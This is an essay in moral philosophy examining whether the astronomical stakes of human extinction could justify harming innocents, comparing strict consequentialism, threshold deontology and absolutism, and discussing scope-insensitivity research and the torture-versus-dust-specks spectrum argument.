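# Strict and threshold consequentialism and the astronomical stakes of existential risk

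## Strict and threshold views of when harm is justified

If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today. According to the argument from astronomical stakes, even a tiny reduction in the probability of human extinction therefore seems to do more good, on average, than any benefit to people living now. Proponents mostly use this argument to support moving money and attention towards preventing catastrophes, but the same reasoning could apply to harming people. Would it be permissible, for example, to kill one innocent person to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion?

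The answer depends partly on whether it is ever right to harm one person to save more, and partly on how much a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everybody is worth. It helps to consider the harm first, without the uncertainty. Suppose an agent can save some number of innocent people for certain, but only by killing one innocent person, and the act has no further effects. The number saved could be two, a thousand, or a billion.

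### Killing one to save two, a thousand or a billion

Strict consequentialism is the view that an act is right exactly when no alternative has better expected consequences. Philosophers more often call it act consequentialism or maximizing consequentialism, and Rawling's *Deontology* discusses much the same view as "simple" consequentialism. A strict consequentialist who values the lives equally kills in all three versions, and thinks it would be wrong not to. The reason, as Cummiskey (2020) explains in *Consequentialism*, is that if the right act is whatever promotes the good, there seem to be no limits on the means, so the theory rules out no action on principle alone.

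Rawling points out that a consequentialist can still count the killing of an innocent person as bad in itself, in addition to the death, but she cannot give special weight to the fact that she would be the killer. In his example, an agent can quell a riot by killing an innocent person, and this is the only way to prevent many other people from doing the same thing elsewhere, so a consequentialist who abhors such killings has to commit one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* makes the same point with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If a killing is worse than a death from organ failure, a consequentialist can say the surgeon should not do it. But if the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them, the choice is between five killings and one, and the verdict again favors cutting up the healthy patient.

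Most consequentialists also say that their principle is a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for choosing them. People who try to calculate the consequences before acting often get them wrong, so they may do better by following ordinary moral rules. This matters a great deal when real people reason about extinction, but it makes no difference to the stipulated case, where the agent knows the outcomes.

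The opposing views all start from constraints. A constraint is a moral rule against doing something to a person, such as killing or torturing them, even when doing it would have better results. A handbook chapter also titled *Deontology* distinguishes constraints from duties that arise from special relationships, such as duties to one's children or to someone one has made a promise to. An agent owes it to everyone, including strangers, not to kill them. This constraint applies to the agent's own conduct, so it can forbid her to kill one person even when that is the only way to stop someone else from killing two.

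Absolutism is the view that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. If the constraint against killing the innocent is one of them, the answer to all three versions is no. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally taken this position on intentionally killing innocent people. Kant took the same position on lying, even to prevent a murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) cites his endorsement of the saying "do justice though the world perish", which is rhetorical in most discussions but states the absolutist view literally when the subject is human extinction.

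Threshold deontology is the view that constraints hold until the harm to be averted reaches a threshold, after which agents may override them. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, defended a view of this kind in a 1989 article on torture. As Alexander (2000) describes it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the same act becomes permissible, or perhaps mandatory, once the number is large enough. A threshold deontologist would presumably allow it to save a billion people.

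Whether a threshold deontologist would allow one murder to prevent a thousand depends on where she sets the threshold. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that the prohibition on murder might be overridden at fifty deaths. Cook's own example of a clear case is one murder that prevents a million. Someone who set the threshold at a million would agree with the absolutist about a thousand. Thresholds may also vary with the wrong in question. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the sliding-scale version, stepping on a baby takes more to justify than stepping on a snail. On the simple version, a single level of awfulness overrides every constraint.

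Rawling has a way of putting the three views on one scale. Think of a constraint as a reason against killing, additional to the badness of the death. The absolutist takes the strength of the reason against killing to be infinite, the threshold deontologist takes it to be large but finite, and the strict consequentialist recognises no additional reason at all. If, rather crudely, we measure the extra reason in lives and call it $C$, then killing one person to save $n$ others is permissible when

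$$n \ge 1 + C.$$

$C = 0$ for a strict consequentialist, and $C = 49$ for someone who takes Nagel's figure at face value. Critics ask what could justify 49 rather than 40 or 400, but the inequality is useful even to people who don't know what value to give $C$.

Accounts differ on whether the constraint still applies once the numbers pass the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, "consequentialism takes over" at this point, which suggests that the constraint no longer applies. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* distinguishes infringing a constraint from violating it. On that account, an agent who kills one person to save a billion infringes the constraint permissibly and so does not violate it, but the constraint still applies to her.

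### The phrase "threshold consequentialism"

"Threshold consequentialism" has no settled use. The rival of strict consequentialism in this debate is normally called threshold deontology or, equivalently, moderate deontology. Someone might call it a form of consequentialism because consequences decide what is right beyond the threshold. Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, comes close to that view and denies that the position is properly deontology. In his example, which Cook recounts, terrorists will destroy a major city unless someone punishes an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the innocent person might be the right decision, but says that nobody makes that decision as a deontologist. He would call the people who make it pluralists. Cook replies that thresholds as high as Nagel's still give constraints far more weight than consequences, and that a theory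 with such thresholds will agree with absolutism about nearly every choice people actually face. He concedes that a theory with very low thresholds would not count as deontology.

There is also a more technical reason for a consequentialist label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an entry on "consequentializing", the project of constructing a version of consequentialism that avoids utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. Threshold deontology seems well suited to this. If the agent's own killings count as worse, by the amount $C$, than killings by other people, then an instruction to bring about the best outcome yields the same verdicts as the inequality above. However, "best" then means something different for each agent, and strict consequentialists generally want a ranking of outcomes that everybody shares.

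The phrase "threshold consequentialism" could mislead, because consequentialists already use "threshold" in a different sense. Case's *Rethinking Demandingness* describes satisficing consequentialism as setting the threshold for permissible action below the best available option, at least sometimes. That threshold concerns how much good an agent has to do. It does not protect the one innocent person, because killing him may be the best act, and the best act is always permissible.

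### Expected value and extinction

When outcomes are uncertain, the expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The handbook chapter on deontology borrows an example from Donald Regan in which one act has an even chance of producing either nothing or 10 units of good, and another is sure to produce 9. The expected value of the gamble is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so the certain option is better by 4. Unknown to the agent, however, the gamble would in fact produce 10. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results has to call the gamble right, even though the agent plainly ought to take the 9. Judging acts by their expected consequences avoids this problem. It is also the only way to evaluate acts that affect extinction risk, because nobody knows their actual results.

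With about 8 billion people alive, the killing that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves $10^{-12} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 0.008$ lives in expectation and kills one person. If only people now alive count, the strict consequentialist rejects it. But if survival would also mean $10^{15}$ future people, an illustrative round figure (Bostrom's estimates run higher), the same act saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and a strict consequentialist who counts those lives must approve of it. Whether anyone is worse off if they never exist is disputed, and someone who thinks nobody is may leave future people out of the sum.

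Philosophers discuss such sums mainly under the heading of existential risk. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) reports Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading consideration in what we should do now, or in its strong form the leading one. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that every recent defence of longtermism relies somehow on how enormous the far future could be. The practical dispute is largely about priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it as a choice between addressing problems such as poverty, global health and climate change, and addressing more speculative future threats.

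None of this requires a longtermist to approve of killing anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, objects that Bostrom is not a consequentialist and that concern about extinction presupposes no particular moral theory. The commenter adds that the dilemma also arises outside extinction, since one can imagine doing something horrendous to innocent people to spare trillions of farmed animals a life of suffering. Both points seem right, and they mean that "extinction would be astronomically bad" does not imply "this person may be killed" without additional premises.

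### What the argument has to assume

With $p$ for the reduction in the probability of extinction and $N$ for the number of lives at stake, the argument for killing one person needs

$$p \times N \ge 1 + C.$$

The left-hand side treats $N$ lives as a single quantity, which requires aggregation, or adding up benefits and harms that fall on different people. Consequentialists usually do this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some would add up the goods within one person's life but not across lives. The case for refusing is that nobody experiences the total. When five people die, each suffers one death and nobody suffers five. In its strongest form, this view holds that five deaths are no worse than one. Few deontologists accept the implication that there is no reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and no reason not to steer it away from one and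 towards five.

Limited aggregation is a less drastic view that allows claims to add up only when each is large enough relative to the claim it competes with. A million headaches might then never outweigh a death, while several deaths still could. The same idea helps explain why many people resist the claim that enough dust specks in enough eyes could be worse than fifty years of torture. Limited aggregation may not help against astronomical stakes, however, because extinction takes a whole life from each person, which is as large a claim as the victim's. A defender would have to say that each person's claim is only to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a life, and is therefore tiny.

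Multiplying by $p$ also assumes that a one-in-a-trillion chance matters exactly one-trillionth as much as a certainty. Someone can accept adding up lives and still doubt this. If tiny probabilities always count in proportion, and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the result is what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* distinguishes this from the more familiar complaint that a theory demands too much, since a theory could require enormous sacrifices but only when the payoff is likely. The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The post reports that Beckstead and Thomas argue that this remedy fails and that Greaves and MacAskill tentatively defend fanaticism. It tries to answer both pairs.

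On the right-hand side, the strict consequentialist sets $C$ to zero, which amounts to assuming that there is no constraint. The threshold deontologist's finite $C$ does little to block the argument. The 1,000 expected lives in the example are already well past Nagel's fifty. They fall short of a threshold of a million, but multiplying $N$ by a thousand closes the gap, and larger values of $N$ are common in writing about the far future. A big enough future exceeds any finite threshold, so only the absolutist's infinite $C$ blocks the argument without further assumptions.

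The threshold deontologist still has other replies, the most natural of which is to deny that expected lives count towards the threshold as much as lives certain to be saved. Nagel seems to have had something like this in mind. In another passage that Cook quotes, he would keep to absolutist restrictions unless the considerations on the other side are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". A one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of extinction may well be weighty, but it is nowhere near certain to save anyone.

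*The train to crazy town*, an essay about effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), raises the worry that a person who accepts even a little utilitarian reasoning has no principled way to avoid its unpalatable conclusions. The worry looks overstated for this particular conclusion. A person can avoid it by adding up lives but refusing to give tiny probabilities proportional weight, or by accepting both and being an absolutist about killing. She probably can't avoid it by relying on a high threshold alone.

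Philosophers test each of these assumptions with different cases. Birds in oil ponds, dust specks and an interrupted football match test whether small harms to many people add up. Bostrom's count of future lives gives the enormous $N$, and the case of a mugger who promises astronomical rewards tests how much weight a tiny $p$ should get. Killing one innocent person to save many tests $C$, and an avalanche case combines $C$ with uncertainty about who will die.

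## Birds in oil ponds: do people's valuations follow the numbers?

Under the inequality $p \times N \ge 1 + C$, a million deaths are exactly a million times as bad as one. Hardly anyone feels this way about large numbers, and a critic of the argument from astronomical stakes might argue that if losing a trillion future lives doesn't seem much worse than losing a billion, perhaps it isn't. The usual reply is that such feelings are poor evidence because they barely respond to the numbers. Psychologists and economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people's valuations rise far less than proportionally with the number affected. The best-known evidence for it is a survey about birds, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, popularized in the essay *Scope Insensitivity*.

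### The survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for the harm to wildlife, including the loss to people who would never go near Alaska but cared about the animals. Economists estimate such losses by contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating the value people place on goods simply because they exist. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to investigate whether the method is accurate.

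*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the results. In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers recruited at two malls in and around Atlanta, Georgia, completed a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl. They read that birds die each year after landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. They also read about a hypothetical federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, with oil companies passing the cost on to consumers. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices to prevent the deaths.

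The team randomly gave each person one of three versions, which differed only in the number of bird deaths. Each version also stated that number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the Central Flyway, the migration route that passes over the ponds.

| Deaths prevented each year | Stated share of the flyway's birds | Mean offer | Median offer | Answers used | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
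| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 | 288 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 | 286 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 | 281 | 0.04 cents |

The mean offer was 10 percent higher for a hundred times as many birds, and the median was the same. The team found no statistically significant difference between any two groups, but individual offers varied widely. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −$21 to +$37 for the third group's mean offer minus the first's. The results are therefore consistent with a modest real increase, but not with proportional offers, which would have given a mean of about $8,000 in the third group.

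These figures leave out 350 of the 1,205 answers. Most came from people who gave no number, or who wrote zero because they objected to the exercise (for example, because they thought oil companies should pay). The team also rejected 49 large offers that were either too big a share of the person's income or statistical outliers. Rejecting these offers could have hidden a real effect if most came from people who read "200,000", but Desvousges and colleagues tried other ways of cleaning the data and report that the conclusions stayed the same.

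Exxon had an interest in this result because it counted against the method its opponents were likely to use. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon influenced neither the choice of studies nor how the team carried them out, and Desvousges recalls that he expected the survey to pass the test. I think a more serious worry is that the dollar figures may not measure anything stable.

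In a companion experiment on oil spills, the team asked some people whether they would pay a stated sum, and 34 percent of those asked about $1,000 said yes. When other people named their own figure, only 3 percent named $1,000 or more.

### Lakes, drinking water and refugees

*Scope Insensitivity* lists several similar results. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one region of the province. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect just one.

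The same thing happens when human lives are at stake. In a survey about chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people offered to pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If the payment and the risk cover the same person and year, people in effect offered about $945,000 per death prevented at the low risk and about $6,300 at the high one.

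Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, whose 1997 paper Yudkowsky also cites, found that people gave far more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. A cure for a disease also had to save many more lives to seem worth funding if the disease killed 290,000 people a year than if it killed 15,000.

Psychologists have proposed at least three explanations. The first is valuation by prototype, which *Scope Insensitivity* takes from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade. People who read about the ponds picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and what they offer depends mainly on how much the picture upsets them. Everyone has roughly the same picture, so everyone offers roughly the same amount, perhaps with a little extra for each additional zero in the number of birds. The second is that people are buying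 a warm glow from having done their duty. How much they pay for it depends on their personality and finances and has nothing to do with birds. The third is that people respond to proportions. Saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 saves 41 percent of them, while saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000 saves less than 2 percent.

None of these explanations fits all the results. Prototypes and warm glow both explain the bird results, but neither predicts that the size of the camp should matter when the number of refugees saved stays the same. Proportional thinking explains the refugee results but has trouble with the bird results, because the share of the flyway saved also rose a hundredfold. It can still explain the flat offers if respondents took both "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" to mean hardly any of the birds. A commenter on the essay concedes that prototypes and warm glow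 are hard to separate by experiment and guesses that both play a role, which seems sensible.

### What the critics say

Each shopper surveyed in Georgia saw only one number of bird deaths, as Boyle points out in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues. People can compare products on a shelf when they shop, but someone who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year has nothing to compare that number with and may not know whether it is a lot. Boyle notes that researchers have since moved towards experiments that show each respondent several levels of damage, and that one such comparison, by Foster and Mourato, found more sensitivity to scope. The lack of a comparison is a good objection to using the survey to set damages. It helps a defender of moral intuitions less, because philosophers usually present a thought experiment with one enormous number and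 nothing to compare it with.

Respondents also have limited budgets, which explains why their offers don't rise in proportion to the number of birds, since nobody was going to offer $8,000 a year. But limited budgets don't explain why offers hardly rise at all. The median offer was $25, and a household that would pay $25 to save 2,000 birds could presumably have paid another $10 to save the other 198,000.

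A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity* has a subtler version of the objection. Faced with a problem too big for one person, he might work out how much would be enough if, say, one person in ten paid it, and offer that amount. His offer would be a fair share of the cost, but a poor measure of how bad he thinks the deaths are. The monograph lends this some support. In early focus groups, Desvousges and colleagues found many people estimating what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team added a sentence to the questionnaire to discourage this, but anyone who still did it had no reason to offer more for more birds, since the same ponds would need the same netting.

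So a person can believe that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000 and still write down $25. The refugee result is harder to explain this way, because the participants were judging a programme and their own money doesn't seem to have been at stake. Even there, someone might reasonably doubt that a programme said to save under 2 percent of a camp would save anyone.

Researchers also dispute how general the finding is. After the bird survey, a panel set up by the US government recommended that surveys used in damage claims be required to pass a scope test, in which separate groups read about different amounts of damage and researchers check whether their answers differ. Defenders of contingent valuation, notably the economist Richard Carson, point to many surveys that pass. Boyle concluded in 2010 that sensitivity to scope remained difficult to show.

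The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a survey passes the test for sensitivity if offers rise by any statistically significant amount. The drinking-water figures that Yudkowsky cites as evidence of insensitivity come from a 1995 paper by Carson himself and Robert Cameron Mitchell. Offers in that paper rose fourfold when deaths rose 600-fold, which clearly shows sensitivity if the question is whether people notice the difference, but falls far short if 600 times the deaths are 600 times as bad. The flat offers in the bird survey are probably an extreme case. It seems far more typical for offers to rise, but much more slowly than the numbers, and the ethical argument requires only this weaker finding.

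### From the survey to the ethics

The ethical argument is a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it comes from. Its main target is the intuition that no number of dust specks could outweigh fifty years of torture. An intuition is good evidence only if it would probably have been different had the truth been different. If people judge the case by comparing a mental image of someone being tortured with one of someone blinking, they will find the torture worse however many people get specks, even if the specks do add up to something worse. The intuition is therefore weak evidence about whether they do.

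This seems right, and it should lower anyone's confidence in the intuition, but it doesn't support the opposite view. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees or at 40. Concluding that value is a sum requires a reason, separate from the survey, to think that the harms add up.

Even calling the shoppers mistaken requires some such reason. It is easy to supply for birds if what matters is their suffering, since the last bird to drown in oil presumably suffers as much as the first. But a respondent who cares about the survival of the waterfowl population could think that losing 2 percent of it a year threatens it no more than losing 0.02 percent. She might be wrong about the ecology, but she would not be making an arithmetic error by valuing the prevention of either loss equally.

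Someone who accepts limited aggregation can similarly say that the specks are too small to count against torture, so people who ignore their number still judge the case correctly. The debunker can reply that people also neglect numbers when limited aggregation implies they matter, as in a choice between more deaths and fewer. That reply is fair against someone who relies only on her intuition about the case, but it has less force against someone with an independent argument for limited aggregation, such as the point that nobody experiences the total.

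The debunking argument applies more directly to the argument from astronomical stakes, where the claims on both sides are whole lives. A feeling that $10^{15}$ deaths are not much worse than 8 billion deserves very little weight. The debunking argument also casts doubt on intuitions about where a threshold lies. If averting fifty deaths feels much the same as averting a million, a threshold deontologist can't rely on her feelings to tell her which of the two numbers should override the constraint on killing. But the bias can't explain why people think it wrong to kill one person to save two, since anyone can picture two people. This argument therefore doesn't undermine the belief that there is a constraint of some strength.

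### A duty to save as many as possible

Yudkowsky wants more than a correction for bias. He argues elsewhere that when human lives are at stake, people have a duty to save as many as they can, a duty as strong as the one to save anyone at all. He considers several reasons someone might disagree. Perhaps the duty is simply to save lives, and both saving one person and saving the world fulfil it. Perhaps saving the world is virtuous, but not billions of times as virtuous as saving one person. Or perhaps one life is already so valuable that adding more makes little difference.

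His answer to the last of these is a story about two deaf children asleep on a railway line. A man pulls one clear, then stops for a soft drink while the train approaches the other. He explains that he has already saved something of unimaginable value, so he has no further reason to act. The excuse is plainly absurd, but a person can reject it without adding anything up, because the second child has her own claim to be rescued, which saving the first did not satisfy.

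Another of his examples does require comparing numbers. A philanthropist spends $10 million on curing a disease that afflicts a hundred people, when the same money has an equal chance of curing one that kills 10,000 out of 100,000 people. The first disease kills at most 100 people, so the difference is hundredfold, as it is between the smallest and largest groups of birds. On reflection, most people, including most deontologists, would agree that the philanthropist should fund the second cure, because funding either one harms nobody and each person who might die would lose the same thing.

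Yudkowsky then claims that someone who knowingly saves one life when he could have saved two is as guilty as a murderer. The examples don't establish this. A deontologist can accept a strong duty to save the greater number and still think that killing is worse than failing to save, which is why she thinks the philanthropist may not murder a bystander to pay for his cure. If failing to save a life were as bad as taking one, $C$ would be zero, so Yudkowsky is assuming the point in dispute.

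## Fifty years of torture or a vast number of dust specks

In October 2007 Yudkowsky asked readers of a blog whether they would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people, a number far too large to write out, each get a speck of dust in the eye. He picked the speck as a candidate for the least bad thing that can happen to anyone. It irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, and the person blinks it away almost without noticing. He wrote that the answer seemed obvious to him but didn't say what it was. Most people who replied chose the specks.

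Many also tried to change the question, for example by pointing out that if even a tiny fraction of the 3^^^3 people are driving when the speck arrives, a great many will crash. Yudkowsky had meant to exclude this. In the discussion under his later essay *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), he explains that the specks have no distant consequences, and that any lasting effects of the torture are no larger than "a moderately sized galaxy". He also chose an example in which nobody is killed, because someone was bound to point out a small chance that the victim would otherwise have lived forever. The person choosing is also not one of the victims.

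The comparison is then between one very great harm and a very large number of tiny ones. The argument from astronomical stakes multiplies a loss by the number of people who would suffer it, however many there are. The dust speck case tests whether this multiplication still makes sense when each person's loss is as small as possible.

### How large 3^^^3 is

The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who used arrows where Yudkowsky types carets. One arrow means raising to a power, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

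$$3\uparrow 3 = 3^3 = 27$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3^{3^3} = 3^{27} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3\uparrow\uparrow(3\uparrow\uparrow 3)$$

The last line is a tower of exponents made up of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of three threes equals about 7.6 trillion. A tower of four is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

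Yudkowsky later switched to a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. It falls between a tower of four threes and a tower of five, so it is minute next to 3^^^3, but he thought it served just as well. A rough calculation suggests that even a googolplex is far more than he needed. Suppose a torture victim has ten moments of awareness a second, and each is 500,000 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so the torture is as bad as

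$$1.6 \times 10^{9} \times 10 \times 500{,}000 = 8 \times 10^{15}$$

specks. Both inputs are guesses, but making the answer a trillion times larger would change nothing. Anyone who simply adds up the harms has to prefer the torture. The people who chose the specks mostly deny that harms to different people add up like this, however, so Yudkowsky needed an argument that doesn't begin by assuming it.

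### From torture to specks in small steps

In January 2008, Yudkowsky answered that he would choose the torture, and he defended this with a spectrum argument. A spectrum argument links a great harm to a trivial one by many small steps, each trading slightly less harm per person for many more people harmed. Yudkowsky starts by comparing one person tortured for fifty years with a googol people ($10^{100}$) tortured for fifty years less one second. The googol tortures are surely worse. He then compares a googol people tortured for some length of time with a googol times as many tortured for a few seconds less. Again, the larger group's torture seems worse. Repeated steps like this, which reduce the intensity as well as the duration, eventually lead to an enormous number of people with specks in their eyes.

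The steps don't have to be anything like as extreme as his. Take 1,000 reductions in harm, each offset by 1,000 times as many victims. The number of people at the end is

$$1{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{3000}.$$

If the torture equals $8 \times 10^{15}$ specks, as guessed above, each step needs to make the harm to each person only about 3.6 percent milder. The known universe could not hold $10^{3000}$ people, but 3^^^3 is vastly larger still. If $10^{3000}$ specks are worse than the torture, then so are 3^^^3 specks.

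The most thorough recent defence of this argument is *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who reduces it to two premises. The first, which he calls Replacement, is that making some suffering very slightly less intense while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people makes things worse. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is worse than B, A is also worse than anything that B is worse than. He illustrates the argument with a person boiled in 200-degree water. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse still, and so on down to a temperature that is merely uncomfortable. Reaching 110 degrees would take 9,000 such steps and $10^{18{,}000}$ people.

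Some readers objected that water a hundredth of a degree cooler might not hurt any less. If so, the argument is stronger, because a hundred people would then suffer exactly what one person suffered before. Others objected that pain has no precise unit, but neither premise needs one, as long as some pains can be a bit milder than others.

Someone who accepts both premises and still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get anyone anywhere. He thinks altruism guided by such preferences helps nobody.

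### Harms that no number of lesser harms can outweigh

The most popular way to avoid the conclusion is to reject Replacement somewhere along the sequence, on the grounds that some harms outrank any number of lesser ones. The philosopher James Griffin held a similar view about good things. He thought fifty years at a very high level of well-being could outrank any number of years barely worth living, so that "enough of A outranks any amount of B". *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) calls this weak superiority and distinguishes it from strong superiority, where any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B.

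The same definitions apply to harms. The strong claim is that a single torture is worse than any number of specks, and the weak claim is only that some number of tortures is worse than any number of specks. Both seem plausible for torture and specks, which differ greatly in severity. But accepting either one also commits us to a claim about harms that are similar in severity.

To see why, say that a harm swamps specks if enough instances of it would be worse than any number of specks. Torture swamps specks on this view, and specks themselves clearly don't. So somewhere in the 1,000 steps, a harm that swamps specks is followed by one that is 3.6 percent milder and doesn't. If enough people suffer the harsher harm, their suffering is worse than any number of specks. But however many people suffer the milder harm, some number of specks is at least as bad. Enough people suffering the harsher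 harm is therefore worse than any number of people suffering the milder one.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove this for any finite sequence, assuming that "at least as good as" is transitive and that any two outcomes are comparable. Anyone who accepts those assumptions and thinks torture is worse than any number of specks must also accept such a break between two nearly identical harms.

How drastic the break must be depends on a further assumption, called Independence. Applied to harms, it means that replacing one harm with a worse one always makes a collection of harms worse, whatever else the collection contains. Given Independence, the break must be of the strong kind, so that a single instance of one harm is worse than any number of instances of a harm 3.6 percent milder, a claim hardly anyone would want to make.

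Without Independence, something gentler is possible. In an example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, each further instance of a good adds half as much value as the one before, so the total never reaches twice the value of the first. Here are their numbers with harms in place of goods:

| Harm | Badness of one | Badness of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Something in between | 3 | 5.25 | 6 |
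| Speck | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

Three of the intermediate harms are worse than one torture, and three specks are worse than one intermediate harm, but no number of specks is as bad as one torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses the result behind this example to answer the spectrum argument. A person can accept that, at every step from torture down to specks, enough slightly milder harms outweigh a single worse one, and still consistently reject the conclusion that enough specks outweigh torture.

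This is a good reply to a spectrum argument about single harms, but Yudkowsky's steps compare whole crowds. Two of the intermediate harms in the table come to 4.5, which no number of specks can match. Someone who holds the view must therefore say that, for some crowd of sufferers, making the pain slightly milder but spreading it to a googol times as many people would not make things worse. Bentham's Bulldog gives this answer in his follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), to a commenter named Raph who raised the gentler version.

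The answer is fair, although it leaves the view looking odd but not refuted. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had already concluded in an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, that the unavoidable breaks are less drastic than people had assumed. They now suggest that the right response may vary with the subject. A break between pleasures that differ slightly in intensity is hard to believe, but a break may be unproblematic if welfare consists of several kinds of good, such as achievement and personal relationships. Pain from hot water looks like the first case. Fifty years of torture is less clear, because it also takes away almost everything else that makes a life worth living, and at some point in the sequence the harms no longer do that. But a life can be ruined to different degrees, so it isn't obvious that this point would be any sharper than the others.

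### Where the break could fall

Several people who replied to Bentham's Bulldog tried to say where the break falls. Avi Parrack, a colleague of his, compared the argument to repeatedly warming a thimble of water by an imperceptible amount while adding 100,000 times as many molecules. There seems to be more water after every step, until it all evaporates. Parrack suggested that nature is full of such transitions and that pain could have one too. A commenter named Elif gave a biological version, writing that specks and torture excite different nerve fibres and that torture sets off a breakdown that no number of minor signals could produce. She proposed about five levels of pain, with any amount at one level taking priority over any amount at the level below.

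Bentham's Bulldog replies to Parrack that water boils because a physical process starts at a certain temperature, whereas nothing comparable happens to badness. That seems inadequate as a reply to Elif, who claims that something in the sufferer does change. But even if she is right, a difference in kind between two pains does not show that one takes priority over any amount of the other. Ice and liquid water differ in kind, as another commenter pointed out, and we can still compare their masses.

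Raph suggested that the break comes where pain becomes unbearable, so that the person would do anything to make it stop. An advantage of this view is that the sufferer cares about the difference. But whether someone can bear a pain might depend on something as irrelevant as the colour of the light in the room. Bentham's Bulldog argues that changing the light could then be worse than inflicting an almost identical pain on a googolplex more people.

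He has another argument that applies wherever the break is. It starts with ten minutes of pain just above the break. Each step shortens the pain by one second and spreads it to 100,000 times as many people, which seems worse. After 599 steps, a very large number of people each feel the pain for one second. A final step replaces each of those seconds with ten minutes of pain just below the break. If that also makes things worse, the milder pain has outweighed the harsher one. Someone who denies this must believe either that one second of the harsher pain is worse than ten minutes of a pain that may be indistinguishable from it, or that one of the first 599 steps did not make things worse. Elif could reply that a second is too short to produce the breakdown she has in mind, but then she needs a break in duration as well.

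### A ceiling on trivial harms

The halving in the table is one case of a more general idea, that the total badness of trivial harms has a ceiling, however many there are. Ibrahim Dagher, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, defends a similar view called "bounded aggregation", although he puts his credence in simple addition as high as 0.4. Bounded aggregation is less distinct from weak inferiority than it may appear, because Karsten Klint Jensen has proved that if numbers can represent how good outcomes are, any good that is weakly inferior to another must have such a ceiling.

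The drawback is that the badness of one person's speck then depends on everyone else's. Yudkowsky objects in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that three lives are one and one and one, however many billions of other people are doing better or worse elsewhere. It is hard to see why a speck in someone's eye in Ohio should matter less because people in another galaxy have specks in theirs.

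The result is much worse if the badness of torture has a ceiling too, because once enough people elsewhere are being tortured, torturing everybody on Earth would add less badness than the first speck did. Putting a ceiling only on trivial harms avoids this, but the defender must then say where trivial harms end, and the abrupt break returns at that point.

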